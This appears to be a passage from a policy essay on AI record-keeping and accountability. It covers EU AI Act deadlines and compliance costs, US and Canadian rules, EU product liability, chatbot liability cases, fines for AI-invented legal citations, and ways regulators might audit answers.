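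According to the regulation, the delay happened because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them, and keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly. Providers of existing generators got four extra months to add marks without disrupting the market. That period ended on 2 December 2026, so regulators have had almost no time to enforce the duty against all generators. Breaches of either duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

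A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system by the new deadline can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A seller could therefore gain by launching before December 2027 and leaving the design unchanged. This is harder for makers of AI assistants, who replace the underlying models every few months, unless regulators decide that a new model is not a significant change.

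Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who wants the logs could object to the delay for the opposite reason, because for another 16 months sellers that don't keep logs can undercut those that do.

### What the duties cost

Much of the argument about the Act's cost goes back to a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies did for the Commission. SQ Magazine reports figures that match the study's headline result, with compliance costing €29,277 a year for one AI model. That includes €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, €7,764 for human oversight and €4,390 for documentation and record-keeping. The total is 17% of €170,000, the study's assumed cost for a typical system. Documentation and record-keeping come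 to 2.6%, which includes writing technical documents for regulators, so the logs themselves should cost less.

The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the 17% figure to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objects that the study behind the 17% figure assumed only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and that the full 17% applies only to a company that doesn't yet meet any of the requirements. Counting only the high-risk 10% is alone enough to reduce the estimate to about €3 billion.

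Ben Mueller, who wrote the higher estimate, replies in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that his figure includes a quality management system, the internal procedures that a provider must have. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already have one. That may be true of a medical device maker, but it is less likely for a start-up with six employees. CEPS estimates that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

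These costs are largely fixed, so they burden small companies most. The table compares two providers of high-risk systems, one giving 120,000 answers a year and the other 120 million. It spreads the cost of setting up the quality system over five years and assumes both companies pay the same amounts, though the larger one would probably pay somewhat more.

| Item | Cost per year | Per answer, small provider | Per answer, large provider |
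|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | 3.7 cents | 0.004 cents |
| All the yearly requirements in the estimate | €29,277 | 24 cents | 0.02 cents |
| New quality management system | €110,000–137,400 | 92–115 cents | 0.09–0.11 cents |

Even a small provider can therefore afford to keep records, but the cost of the quality system could force it out of the market. The 2026 amendments reduce this burden but do not remove it. Small and medium-sized companies may set up a simpler quality system, and they and somewhat larger firms may use a shorter form for their technical documents.

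Later estimates cover different things, so they don't show how much it costs to keep a log. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest rules then under discussion for general-purpose models, the large models that underlie other products, at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. Because that investment is huge, the percentages are a poor guide to the cost for a company that builds one insurance assistant. Clifford Chance (2025) cites a Commission estimate that the wider package of digital reforms would save up to €6.055 billion by 2029. But the package also changes data and privacy law, and the Delors Centre calls its estimated savings overly simplistic and one-sided. A complete estimate would also count the errors that go undiscovered when companies keep fewer records.

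### Rules in the United States and Canada

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose publicly available AI generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark of origin in the images, video and audio their systems make, offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting content from their own systems. The law does not cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

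The same amendment requires large online platforms to detect marks and show users what the marks contain, starting in January 2027. This addresses the patchy labeling found in the earlier tests of social media platforms.

In finance, older record-keeping rules already apply to AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. If a broker's AI assistant emails a client about a bond, the firm has to keep the email. The rule doesn't clearly cover everything the model used or wrote in the process, such as the passages it retrieved or a draft that nobody sent.

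In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 financial firms a combined $1.1 billion, about $70 million each, for failing to keep text messages in which employees discussed business. None of those cases concerned AI, and the SEC didn't have to show that any customer had lost money. Fines that large can make a firm keep records even if it expects no one to sue.

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, will apply new guidance on models, known as E-23, to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. It covers AI models, including those bought from other companies. An institution has to keep an inventory of its models, rate their risks, document how they work and monitor them. A Canadian insurer, for example, would have to know which model drafts its claims emails and who approved its use. But those records describe the model, so an insurer could keep them all and still be unable to reconstruct a single email.

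### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for harm after it occurs. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave it unchanged. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a company under the directive itself and has to wait for the national law.

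Under the directive, software is a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and so is an AI system. The producer of a defective product is liable even if it wasn't careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's computers. The directive therefore works in stages:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
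2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, within limits that protect trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

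A company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so the third step may not apply. But a court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, and the directive's preamble gives a missing logging function as an example. This presumption applies only if some law requires the log. The EU has postponed the AI Act's logging duty to December 2027, which has probably weakened the presumption for high-risk AI during the directive's first year.

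The directive wouldn't help the policyholder with the wrong deductible, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. If the assistant had instead told her she could safely switch the electricity back on in a flooded house, and she was hurt, she could claim for the injury. But the company might argue that the advice was information, which the preamble says is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad answer is information or a defect in the software that produced it. The Commission also proposed easier rules of proof for claims based on an AI company's fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

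### Two chatbots in court

Canadian and American judges have ruled differently on false statements by chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

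The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that the customer could have read it there, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the site against another.

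Under the ruling, the company that offers an answer bears the cost of checking it. Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot's answer cited a page that contradicted it, so the clerk's employer couldn't count on a link to the policy to excuse a wrong deductible. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and the airline had to pay only about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. The customer also had a screenshot of the conversation, and someone without one would have depended on the airline's records.

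In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for the AI company. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. OpenAI won because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters had suffered no damage that the law would compensate. The journalist took about an hour and a half to establish that the statement was untrue, which would cost $45 at the clerk's hourly rate.

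These cases involve different kinds of claims, and Air Canada was speaking to its own customer, but they still create different incentives. If a warning is enough to avoid liability, a seller can add one sentence to the screen for almost nothing and leave checking to the user. A company answering questions about its own fares or policies is less able to rely on a warning, and better evidence for its answers may save it money.

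### Do penalties make lawyers check?

Court filings are the best place to test whether penalties lead to more checking. Judges have fined lawyers for citing AI-invented cases since 2023, when a New York court imposed a $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca*, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, along with a few unconfirmed allegations. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The true number of bad filings must be higher, because some go unnoticed and judges don't write about all the rest.

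Most cases end without a fine. Among fifty entries dated between 22 April and 6 May 2026 in a May copy of the database, 28 involved people representing themselves, and none had to pay. Of the 18 that involved lawyers, nine list sums between $1,000 and $17,200, with a median of $2,500. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a far larger penalty in Alabama, where an order made a lawyer pay more than $55,000 in the other side's fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice.

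New cases are appearing much more often than in 2025, but the rate seems to have levelled off during 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 cases in late December 2025. About 90% were from that year, which is fewer than two a day. The database then grew by about 5.3 cases a day until early May 2026, and by about 5.1 a day from May to October. These rates are rough because new entries can include older decisions that Charlotin has only just found.

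Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI policy at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

Penalties may still have an effect. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI, and if that number tripled while incidents of invented citations doubled, the error rate per AI-drafted filing would have fallen. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they may be catching a larger share. A partial test is to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves, whom courts rarely fine. If fines worked well, incidents involving lawyers should at least grow more slowly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically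 verifying citations?*, found steady growth in both groups.

The fines may simply be too small and too unlikely. Suppose that 2% of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case, that courts notice half of these and that half of the lawyers they catch pay $2,500. The expected fine is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $2,500 = $12.50,

which pays for less than four minutes of work at $200 an hour. That is enough to justify running a program that looks up each citation, but not to justify reading 25 cases. Lawyers also risk their reputations, their clients' cases and their licenses, so many have better reasons to check than the fine. The ones who appear in the database may underestimate those risks or trust their tools too much. In three of the nine cases with a payment, the database names a product sold for legal research, from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, as the tool the lawyer used.

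Judges and arbitrators, who are meant to catch such errors, have missed them too. In a Georgia murder case, the state's supreme court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order because of invented citations. The database attributes the bad material to both the prosecutor and the judge. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on cases that didn't exist.

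Some courts now require evidence of checking at the time of filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports an amended state rule under which filers must verify that their authorities exist and that their citations are accurate. Signing such a statement takes almost no effort, so a careless lawyer may sign without checking. An automatic check of every filing, of the kind Liu and colleagues explore, would be harder to evade. If it raised the chance of detecting an invented case from 50% to nearly 100%, the expected fine in the example would nearly double without any change in the penalty. The check would be less reliable at catching real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed.

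#### A refund in Australia

Companies can also lose money on unchecked AI work without being sued or fined. In 2025, the Australian government paid Deloitte, a consulting firm, about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that the report attributed a nonexistent book to a colleague of his. The report also contained other nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last installment, a little under A$100,000.

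The original report listed 141 references and the corrected one listed 127. At ten minutes per reference and A$200 an hour, checking all 141 would have cost A$4,700. That would have been worthwhile if Deloitte faced at least a one-in-twenty chance of paying the refund, even without counting the damage to its reputation. But the department accepted the report without catching the mistakes. It got money back because it had published the report, which let an outsider who knew the field read it. A client that keeps its consultants' reports private doesn't get that outside scrutiny.

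### Paperwork or checkable answers

One objection to record-keeping laws is that they make companies produce documents without making their AI systems' answers easier to check. The AI Act's logging duty doesn't require a cited clause to support the claim, and a complete log may show only that the assistant opened the wrong version of a policy. The customer doesn't get to see the log. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Such a company could pass a casual inspection without being able to explain a particular answer.

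A small company that has to pay for the paperwork first may also not have the money left to check its answers. A new quality system would cost the small provider €110,000 a year. At €60 an hour, that money could pay for 22,000 five-minute checks, enough for 18% of its answers. Checking only the riskiest tenth, as in the earlier example, would cost €60,000.

This is a good argument against expensive procedures for small companies, but a weaker one against logs. A log costs far less than a quality system, and without a log an investigator may never learn why the deductible was wrong. The 2026 amendments also let the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data and explain their systems. A firm has a reason to keep a particular log easy to find if it knows an outsider may ask for it.

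Regulators could also test the answers directly. An inspector could draw 400 answers at random from a company's log and have someone check whether the cited clause supports each one. If each check cost $5, the test would cost $2,000, and it would estimate the share of supported answers to within about five percentage points. The company couldn't prepare by polishing a few examples, because it wouldn't know which answers the inspector would choose. The inspector would need a complete log to draw from.
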